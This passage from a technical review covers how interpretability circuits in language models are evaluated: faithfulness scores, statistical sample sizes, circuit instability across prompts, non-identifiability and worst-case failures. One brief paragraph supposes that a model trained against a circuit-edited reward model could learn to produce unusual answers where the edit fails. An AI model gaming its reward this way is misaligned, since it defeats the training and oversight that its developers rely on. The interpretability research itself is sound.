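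The output measure also interacts with the ablation. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all the activations with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit. These activations contained evidence for a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the sport, not to describe a full circuit.

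Another choice is whether to score a circuit on the prompts that researchers used to find it. If they select features by the effects measured on a few sentences, some will be selected because of quirks in those sentences. Scoring the circuit on the same sentences then makes it look better than it would on new ones. Hanna and Mueller had 24 sentences of each type and used them for both purposes. They found that their circuits lacked many features for words that occurred in only one sentence. When computing the faithfulness score, they therefore included all the features in the model's first layers in the Pythia circuits, even those the search had not selected.

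Testing on new sentences from the same templates would remove this bias but not the distribution mismatch. Wang and colleagues used the same 15 templates for the search and the test. Testing on new sentences also would not show whether a new search on other prompts would find the same circuit.

### Sample sizes for averages

Once researchers have made all these choices, a faithfulness score is an average over a defined population, and they can calculate how precisely they have measured it. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes scores of this kind as

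θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here θ is the estimand, the input X comes from a stated input distribution, the intervention I comes from a stated intervention distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives the number of independent runs n that guarantees a margin of error of ±ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

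For a margin of ±0.05 at 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the formula gives

n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 738

A margin of ±0.01 takes 18,445 runs, 25 times as many. By the rule of three, 738 tests without a failure would put an upper bound of about 0.4% on the failure rate. The margin for an average is much wider because the formula allows for scores that vary from 0 to 1.

The formula assumes that researchers choose n in advance and look at the result once. In practice, they often check results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good. Each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to push the average past the target. With ordinary 95% intervals, checking at five evenly spaced points raises the chance that at least one interval misses the true score from 5% to about 14%, and with unlimited checks a miss is practically certain.

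A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every run, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true value, so researchers can stop whenever they like. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, which makes each interval wider. After 738 runs, the margin is about ±0.11 instead of ±0.05, and reaching ±0.05 takes about 4,170 runs.

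Asiaee also uses a more efficient version based on betting. For each possible value of the average, a hypothetical gambler bets on whether the next scores will be above or below it. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows to 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. The method rules out every value for which the money grows that much. It rules out wrong values quickly when scores vary little. In Asiaee's experiments, this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs.

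Choosing among candidates also requires a correction. If researchers score 100 circuits and report the best one, its score is probably too high. Asiaee suggests a simple correction, which is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, a margin of ±0.05 for each then takes 1,659 runs instead of 738, if researchers fix that number in advance.

### Certified scores for GPT-2 and MNIST

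Asiaee applied the method to circuits for the indirect-object task, using a measure called recovery. The test starts from a run on a corrupted sentence and copies in the circuit's activations from a run on the original sentence. Recovery is the share of the difference in output that this restores:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

Asiaee sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so an overshoot counts as full recovery. The table shows how many runs the betting method took to certify, at 95% confidence, that average recovery was above a threshold.

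| Circuit | Measured recovery | Runs to certify 0.90 | Runs to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

These are small samples for such precise claims. Recovery also hardly distinguishes a circuit of 3 heads from one of 13. The three heads are name movers, and their activations come from a run of the whole model on the original sentence, so those activations already contain the answer that earlier heads helped compute. High recovery shows that the answer passes through these heads, but not that they could compute it without the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues instead kept the circuit and ablated everything else, so their 87% and Asiaee's 97% measure different things.

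In a second experiment, Asiaee tested simplified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST. Each version kept some of the 512 units in one layer. For each test, he took two images and replaced some of the kept units' activations on the first image with their activations on the second. He made the matching replacements in the original network and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. The table shows how often they agreed when the simplified version kept 256 units.

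| How the method simplified the layer | Each unit swapped with 10% probability | Each unit swapped with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the units whose activations vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merged units with learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Kept random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

All three versions passed a threshold of 0.90 at 10% swaps, and none did at 50%. A fourth method failed at both. The inputs were the same kind of images throughout, so whether a version passed depended on the intervention distribution. Neither swap rate is the correct one, because heavier swapping tests the explanation more severely but may also create combinations of activations that no real image produces. The version with random units passed at 10%, so a pass at that level is weak evidence that the chosen units are the ones that matter.

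At 50% swaps, the score also depended on how Asiaee measured disagreement. Counting how often the networks' answers differed gave a fidelity of 0.674, while comparing their probabilities gave 0.578, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. At 20% swaps or fewer, the choice made no detectable difference.

Asiaee states that the method certifies a score for a given measure and distribution, but doesn't guarantee that the measure captures "the desired notion of mechanistic truth". Of the three gaps, it controls sampling error but not distribution mismatch or measurement bias. Failures on rare inputs are also possible even when the average score is certified.

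### Tests against a standard

A precise score still doesn't show whether a circuit is good. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) set three strict standards:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** After researchers ablate the circuit, the performance of what remains on a prompt should reveal nothing about how well the full model does on that prompt.
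- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. Removing it should change the circuit's output more than removing most edges that Shi and colleagues had added at random.

They applied these tests to six published circuits. Two came from models compiled from programs, so their true circuits are known. The others were the indirect-object circuit, an induction circuit (which continues a repeated sequence), a docstring circuit (which fills in variable names in code documentation) and a greater-than circuit (which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year).

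| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass (the appendix implies a fail) |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, the indirect-object circuit came closest to equivalence, but it scored higher than GPT-2 on only 24% of prompts. The equivalence test does not account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, even though one that scored far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

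A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they find no significant departure from the standard, so passing is easier with fewer prompts. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of 40 text sequences. Its measured dependence, rounded to 0.001, was the same as that of the indirect-object and docstring circuits, which failed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss a real departure.

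Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones, a much easier standard. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they do contain parts of the model that matter for the task, even though they fail the strict tests. They also contain parts that don't seem to matter, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

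The ablation method affected these comparisons too. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from sentences with changed names or dates, ablating the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This odd result disappeared with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit's quality.

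## Is the same circuit found when the prompts change?

Faithfulness tests evaluate a circuit that a search has already found. The same search on other prompts might have found a different circuit that scores just as well. To call a circuit the mechanism for a task, researchers therefore also need to know how much the search result depends on the prompts sampled.

### Finding a circuit by averaging

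Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit largely by hand. Researchers now mostly use automated searches over a network's edges, the connections between its components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the usual count. A typical search has three steps:

1. On each prompt, it scores every edge by how much the output changes when the edge carries its activation from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with a different name.
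2. It averages each edge's scores over all the prompts in the dataset.
3. It keeps the edges with the largest averages, ignoring plus and minus signs, and drops any that lead nowhere.

In the statistical framing of Méloux and colleagues, each dataset average only estimates the edge's true average over all relevant prompts. Step 3 then turns each estimate into a yes or a no, so a tiny error can decide whether an edge belongs to the circuit. In this invented example, the search keeps the top three of five edges:

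| Edge | True average | Estimate from sample 1 | Estimate from sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.92 (kept) | 0.88 (kept) |
| B | 0.60 | 0.58 (kept) | 0.61 (kept) |
| C | 0.31 | 0.32 (kept) | 0.29 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 (kept) |

No estimate is off by more than 0.03, but the two circuits share only A and B. Their Jaccard index is 2/4, or 0.5. If two circuits of equal size share a fraction s of their edges, the index is s/(2 − s), so an index of 0.8 means they share about 89% of their edges.

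### Fast approximations

Exact scores require separate runs of the network for every edge and every prompt. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) instead estimates the scores of all edges on a prompt from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. An edge's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when its activation changes slightly. EAP multiplies this rate by the full change that patching would make:

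score ≈ gradient × (corrupted activation − original activation)

This works well if the rate stays constant between the two activations. Suppose the output rises by 2 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the output by 2. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

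The variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, moves from one prompt to the other in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. In the example, the gradient is 2 on a third of the path and zero on the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives the correct value, −2.

### Overlap between samples

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the scores and the circuits vary. They used the indirect-object task, the greater-than task and subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions.

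For GPT-2 small, they calculated exact scores on two of the tasks. An edge's score typically varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation in exact scores must be real, since an edge can matter more for one sentence than for another, but EAP adds error. When the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts is typically off by 10%, which is more than the difference of about 3% between the true averages of C and D in the invented example.

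To see how this affects circuits, they used the bootstrap, a standard method for estimating sampling error. They drew prompts at random from a dataset, with repeats allowed, until they had a new dataset of the same size, which on average leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. They did this 100 times, using EAP-IG to search for a circuit each time. In separate tests, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

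The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| What changed | Jaccard index, all results | Jaccard index, five shared cases | Circuit error, all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 |

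The five shared cases are the combinations of model and task that appear in all three tests. They exclude the agreement task, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase because its prompts are so simple.

The bootstrap produced the least stable circuits, which is surprising because new datasets also contain sampling error and, all else being equal, should change the circuit about as much. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, the average circuit error was 66% in the bootstrap test and 15% with new datasets, a difference that is hard to attribute to the choice of prompts alone. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the kind of prompt than to sampling noise, but this doesn't explain why new samples would be less noisy. The tests may have differed in some other way, such as dataset size.

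To call a circuit stable, they propose requiring an average index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, though they stress that this is tentative. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on agreement passed, with an index of 1.00. The other seven had indices between 0.33 and 0.69. The circuit that passed consisted of a single edge, which was not among the 21 edges that a different version of EAP-IG found for the same task.

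Many of these circuits were also poor explanations. The instruction-following Llama's circuits for the indirect-object task had at most about a dozen edges and disagreed with the model on roughly 70% of prompts. Nobody should rely on such circuits, so it matters less if they are unstable. GPT-2 small is a fairer case. Its circuits for the same task had about 20 edges, an error of 11% and an average index of 0.67.

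*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more stable circuits, with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0 between circuits found from three different samples in each of four language models. Three samples are far fewer than 100, but the result suggests that instability is not inevitable. Méloux and colleagues caution that they tested only the EAP family of methods, on three simple tasks, and that the Jaccard index treats every edge as equally important.

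### Reducing the noise

Wu and colleagues trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG calculates its scores. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, as if the activation moved evenly from one prompt to the other. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step:

CEAP score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in activation during step k)

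Suppose an edge's activation changes by 0.2, 1.0 and 0.2 in three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is the value CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1.4 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets about 0.93, so it would rank this edge above one with a true effect of 0.6. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks contributions correctly whenever the output is a plain sum of them, and that EAP-IG can fail to do so. Transformers are more complicated than a plain sum, so the proof doesn't guarantee that CEAP ranks their edges correctly in practice.

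The experiments compared CEAP and EAP-IG on four models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using the same three tasks. For each task, they used four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits found by CEAP overlapped with one another more than those found by EAP-IG, or about as much. But they were not consistently more faithful, so CEAP mainly improved reproducibility.

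### Different circuits for different templates

Wu and colleagues ran these comparisons separately for each sentence template because they had found that the template affects the circuit. They had searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups according to the template. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

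They also tested whether a circuit found on one sentence works on another. One sentence began "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the other began "The teachers the parent". On the second, the full model favoured the correct verb form by 12 percentage points and the sentence's own circuit favoured it by 7, but the circuit from the senators sentence favoured the wrong form by 22. The reverse swap did much less harm, reducing the preference for the correct form from 34 points to 26. This single pair of sentences shows that transfer can fail badly, but it isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

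Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal" because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Their conference abstract calls it impossible. This doesn't follow from the number of phrasings alone. Their list for the agreement task contains 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version, but the circuits formed only two clear groups. If the number of groups stays small as researchers add patterns, a few circuits could cover the task, though it would be hard to know that no further group exists.

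The split was also less extreme in small models trained to write code, where circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.21 to 0.45. Random circuits of the same size would have an index of about 0.03. Models trained with most of their weights set to zero still used different circuits for different templates, although Wu and colleagues had hoped they might use one circuit for all of them.

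### The conflict over paraphrasing

An overlap of 0.80 between paraphrases seems hard to reconcile with almost no overlap between templates. Wu and colleagues and *Certified Circuits* (2026) both cite Méloux and colleagues as evidence that paraphrasing changes circuits dramatically, although in the averages above, paraphrasing changed them least.

The results conflict partly because they come from different tasks. The 0.80 comes from the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, while the clearest split between templates is on the agreement task, so the paraphrasing results don't contradict that split.

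But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues report that circuits depend on the template in the indirect-object task too. Another group found something similar with a different search method. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) showed that circuits for single indirect-object prompts cluster into families, according to the summary by Makou, Niu and colleagues in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

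The two studies also differ in that Méloux and colleagues compare circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compare circuits for single prompts. An averaged circuit can be stable even if the model uses two separate mechanisms. Suppose that a model uses edge A on half of its prompts and edge B on the other half, and that each edge has an effect of 1 when the model uses it and 0 otherwise. On any large, evenly mixed dataset, both edges average about 0.5, so the search finds the same circuit every time. The Jaccard index between circuits from two such datasets is 1, while the index between the circuits for an A prompt and a B prompt is 0.

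Circuit size may also matter. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues typically kept about 20 edges, while Wu and colleagues kept 6,000. The strongest 20 edges could be the same for every template even if thousands of weaker ones differ. A direct test would make both kinds of comparison on the same templates, with circuits of the same size.

### When more data does not help

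If circuits differ only because of sampling noise, larger datasets should make them converge. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found this pattern in image models, where stability rose steadily with dataset size. But if several circuits are equally good, no amount of data can single one out as correct, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies identifiability to explanations of neural networks. A quantity is identifiable if different values of it would always produce different data. Whether an explanation is identifiable depends on which questions it has to answer, what form it may take, and how researchers measure its errors. It is identifiable if exactly one candidate explanation has the lowest expected error.

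Circuits can fail this condition when a model has redundant pathways. Suppose that pathways A and B can each carry the name "Mary" to the output, and that the model answers correctly if at least one of them works. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both match the model on every prompt, so testing more prompts can't distinguish them. Removing either pathway alone from the full model doesn't change its answers, so a search that patches one pathway at a time might miss both. GPT-2 small has some of this redundancy, since backup heads compensate when researchers ablate the name movers.

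If researchers remove A and B together, the model fails, which shows that the two pathways back each other up. This supports the explanation that the model has two sufficient pathways, but it doesn't establish either one as the only true circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that once the prompts and the intervention are fixed, the average effect of patching a component is identifiable, but whether the mechanism resides in that component is not.

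*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate circuit, and found multiple circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. Checking every candidate is impossible in a language model, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are also common there when the model's confidence in its answer is low, and less common when it is high.

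Finding the same circuit across datasets can't rule out non-identifiability, meaning that other circuits might fit equally well. With unlimited prompts, every average converges to its true value, so a fixed search method returns the same circuit each time (unless edges are exactly tied at the cutoff). Researchers have to change the method as well as the data to find circuits that the original method would never choose.

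When Méloux and colleagues did this for the instruction-following Llama on the greater-than task, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges. Each circuit's answer differed from the model's on about 20% of prompts. The circuits may be two equally good explanations, or neither may contribute much. Comparing them with a circuit that has no edges would help show which is the case. Méloux and colleagues say their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it.

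*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, varied the method far more systematically. It tried 15,840 combinations of published settings on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.04. Mahale also briefly described each circuit by its size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers. These descriptions differed for 73.2% of pairs. Holding the random draw of prompts fixed left this figure almost unchanged, at 73.1%, while holding the output measure fixed lowered it to 59.4%.

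Differences in circuit size exaggerate the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and the index for a 10-edge circuit and a 200-edge circuit that contains it is only 0.05. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, the two circuits were still in different parts of the model in 27% of pairs. The figure for random circuits was 38%, so the search finds some real structure.

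### A stable core

Some researchers reply that circuits can differ in most of their edges but share the ones that produce the behavior. Méloux and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. When they varied many settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, they found 330 circuits containing 464 different edges in total, but only a few edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits (seven according to their text, four according to their list of frequencies). In the image models, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of runs.

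Similar patterns appear in work with SAE features. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two samples had an index of 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering vectors built from them were almost identical. This is expected, according to the paper, because the method averages over many features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how a model comes to represent concepts such as toxicity, and found that the most predictive features recurred across prompts 6 to 21 times as often as random ones.

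Frequent edges are only candidates for a core, since an edge could recur in every circuit and still do little. Makou and colleagues tested what the shared edges can do. Their main task was copying, where the model should predict "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, added a mixed condition, and searched for circuits three times per condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Edges found only in one band also improved performance in the others, even though the circuits looked specialised for common or rare words. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

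A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks to follow two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Their tests detected the difference in all six networks. In the Pythia models, the tests could still have missed a very small accuracy advantage, about 0.01 to 0.03, for circuits in their own band. They could also have missed differences at particular word positions or between features inside one component.

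Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component that appears in a circuit, including many that the search did not select. This raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges, so a supposed core could pass the looser test because of edges outside it.

Mahale disputes that different circuits usually share one mechanism, having found that the circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.015. Both results could be correct, because Mahale's circuits came from many methods and differed greatly in size, while Makou and colleagues used one search method and changed the words in the prompts.

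The agreement task would be a good place to test for a core. Makou and colleagues found one there too, in all five Pythia models, but they varied word frequency and not the sentence templates that divided GPT-2 small's circuits into two groups. Researchers could keep only the edges that recur across some templates and measure performance on templates not used in the search. If the shared edges form a core, they should do much better than the same number of random edges from the same circuits, and ablating them in the full model should impair its performance on every template. If the model still predicted the right verb on some templates after the ablation, it would have another way of doing the task there.

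## Can a faithful circuit fail on rare inputs?

Even if every search finds the same circuit and its faithfulness score is precise, that score is still an average over prompts. Suppose a researcher certifies an average recovery of 0.95. A circuit can reach this average by restoring all of the model's behaviour on 95% of prompts and none of it on the other 5%:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

A circuit that recovers 95% of the behaviour on average could recover 95% on every prompt. It could also recover everything on 90% of prompts and only half of the behaviour on the other 10%. Estimating the average more precisely doesn't show which is true.

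Asiaee allows researchers to look for failures during a test. If some interventions go badly, researchers can try similar ones more often and correct for this with importance sampling. As long as they draw half of the interventions by the original rule, no result gets more than twice its usual weight. This can reveal failures sooner, but the certified number is still the average over the original distribution. The prompts still come from that distribution too, so rare prompts are no more likely to appear.

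An average may be good enough for someone who wants to know how a model usually completes a sentence, but safety claims are more often about exceptions. A model that gives dangerous instructions in one conversation in 10,000 behaves well on average, but people who want those instructions will look for the prompts that produce them. If researchers use a circuit to edit a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, the model being trained may also learn to produce the unusual answers on which the edit fails.

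### The worst prompts for three circuits

The reward-model example comes from *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who call it speculative. They looked for the prompts on which three published circuits (for indirect objects, docstrings and the greater-than task) differ most from the full model.

For each circuit, they drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones, and combined them into a million pairs. They tested each pair with resample ablation, taking the replacement activations from the corrupted prompt. They then compared the circuit's output with the full model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

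D = Σ M(w) × ln( M(w) / C(w) )

Here M(w) is the probability that the full model gives to w as the next token, C(w) is the circuit's probability for it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is 0 if the model and the circuit give every token the same probability, and it has no upper limit. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 100%, D is about 0.7 when the circuit gives "Mary" 50%, 4.6 at 1%, and 13.8 at one in a million.

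The table shows the results for freely mixed pairs and for a second run with matched pairs.

| Circuit | Mixed: mean | Mixed: maximum | Matched: mean | Matched: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The free mixing is open to objection because, in the original dataset for the indirect-object task, a corrupted prompt changed the names but kept the same place and object. In the mixed pairs, the circuit might process a sentence about a basketball in a house while the rest of the network supplied activations from a sentence about a drink in a garden. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixing by pointing out that the published explanation of the circuit involves only names and repetition, so the place and object shouldn't matter. But the researchers who found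 the circuits had not tested them this way.

Matching the pairs reduced the average divergence of the indirect-object circuit by almost 90%, but the maximum by only 40%. The worst matched pair had 15 times the average divergence for matched pairs, while the worst mixed pair had about three times the average for mixed pairs. The objection therefore explains most of the high average, but extreme failures remain even when the pairs are matched.

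Some of the mixed results also conflict with the outputs printed beside them. On one pair with a divergence of 13.35, the model and the circuit both rank "Erica" first. Based on its raw scores, the model appears to give this name a probability near 1, so a divergence of 13.35 would mean the circuit gives it a probability of about one in 600,000. But GPT-2 has roughly 50,000 tokens, so the top-ranked one must have a probability of at least about one in 50,000. Either the divergence or the printed output is probably wrong. The matched results fit their printed outputs better and are safer to rely on.

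In one matched example, Stephen and Jacob had fun at a house, and the prompt ended with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's answer was "Stephen", but the circuit strongly preferred "Jacob". The circuit chose the repeated name in all ten bad pairs that the paper prints from the matched run. These are failures in choosing between two names, which is the behavior the circuit is supposed to explain.

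Many of the worst prompts for this circuit involved romantic objects, especially kisses and necklaces. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but active in romantic ones. They didn't test this, and romance can't be the whole explanation, because four of the ten worst mixed pairs were about a basketball. The dataset contained only eight objects: ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack. The circuit might do even worse on other objects, and they raise the example of an atomic bomb.

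Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst mixed pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the ordinary prompt had no such parameter. The greater-than circuit did much better, giving the same most likely answer as the model even on its ten worst mixed pairs. Searching for the worst cases can therefore also increase confidence in a circuit.

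### Sample sizes for percentiles

The largest divergence in a sample may be far below the largest in the population. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore calculate how many pairs it takes to put an upper bound on a percentile. The 95th percentile, for example, is the divergence that 95% of all pairs stay below. The method has three steps:

1. Draw n pairs independently and sort them by divergence.
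2. Add a safety margin to the percentile. With a margin of one point, use the divergence 96% of the way up the list. In a sample of 1,282 pairs, this is the 1,231st smallest.
3. Calculate the chance that this value is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. It is too low only if 1,231 or more of the 1,282 pairs fell below the true percentile. Each pair does so with a probability of 95%, so the binomial distribution gives the answer, which is that the bound holds with about 95% confidence.

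| Percentile | Safety margin | Confidence | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 4 points | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 1 point | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 0.5 points | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99.9th | 0.05 points | 99.9% | 31,236 |

A wider margin requires fewer pairs but gives a looser bound. With 59 pairs, the bound is the largest divergence in the sample, as in the rule of three.

The million mixed pairs aren't independent, because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 draws, which lowers the confidence to about 92% for the 95th percentile with a one-point margin. They drew the matched pairs independently, so a million of them are enough to bound the 99.9th percentile with near certainty. In that sample, one pair in 1,000 had a divergence above 3.85 on the indirect-object task. If the model assigns all its probability to one name, a divergence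 that high means the circuit gives that name a probability of about 2% or less.

These bounds cover only sentences the templates can generate, which never mention a ninth object. Even within the templates, a bound on the 99.9th percentile allows any kind of failure on the remaining 0.1% of pairs.

### Extreme scores from small denominators

Not every terrible score on a single prompt reflects a large failure. Wu and colleagues studied a common measure of unfaithfulness:

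U = | 1 − Q(circuit) / Q(model) |

Q is the change in the output measure, such as the logit difference, between the corrupted prompt and the original. In this invented example, the circuit is off by 0.2 on both prompts:

| | Q(model) | Q(circuit) | Gap | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 20 |

The second score is 400 times as bad only because the denominator is so small. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores tended to occur where Q(model) was close to zero, while the plain gap tended to be larger where Q(model) was large. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but some larger circuits scored around 80. Averaging over different prompts can't be the main cause, because scores also varied widely when the team searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. *Query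 Circuits* (2025) also reports that the ratio is unstable on single questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

Small denominators don't explain the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, because KL divergence doesn't divide by the model's effect. A small gap between the model's scores for two answers can still matter, although Wu and colleagues call the variation between prompts "largely benign". If the model scores "Mary" only 0.01 above "John", an error of 0.2 in the wrong direction makes the circuit output "John".

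### Prompts the model gets wrong

Such close calls matter to anyone explaining a model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether circuits make the same mistakes as the models they describe. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right. On the prompts that the model got wrong, the circuit gave the same wrong answer only 15.2% of the time and the correct name the other 84.8%, so it is better at the task than the model it should describe.

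An overall score hides how few of the model's errors the circuit reproduces, because those errors are so rare. The circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, and would still agree on 98.6% if it reproduced none of the errors. Circuits from three automated search methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, although those methods aimed to match the model's output, including its mistakes.

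Rarity only partly explains why a circuit fails to reproduce a model's errors. Errors were common in one set of science questions, where Gemma 2 2B got 38% of the prompts wrong. A circuit found on that set, with 1% of the model's edges, still reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in a search for indirect-object circuits, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

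A circuit might also reproduce errors less often because the model was nearly undecided when it made them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by similar margins. In one case with a Llama model, this matching lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors, so small margins explained the whole gap. But some of the gap remained for every indirect-object circuit they tested.

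On new prompts, the 26-head circuit reproduced 14% of the model's 225 errors. Adding attention heads at 63 combinations of head and word position raised this to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors, and shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name reproduced 20%. Most of the missing errors therefore depend on particular components that the circuit leaves out.

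Some of these components carry information about the object. The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object in those prompts with what they would have read from the word "snack", the larger circuit gave the correct name on 107 of them. Much of the effect passed through the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

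This partly supports the suspicion that components outside the published circuit respond to certain objects, and it weakens the argument that place and object shouldn't matter to the mechanism. It doesn't show that romance is the relevant property, since we can't tell from the experiment which aspect of an object's meaning affects the answer. The detailed study also covers only one circuit.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

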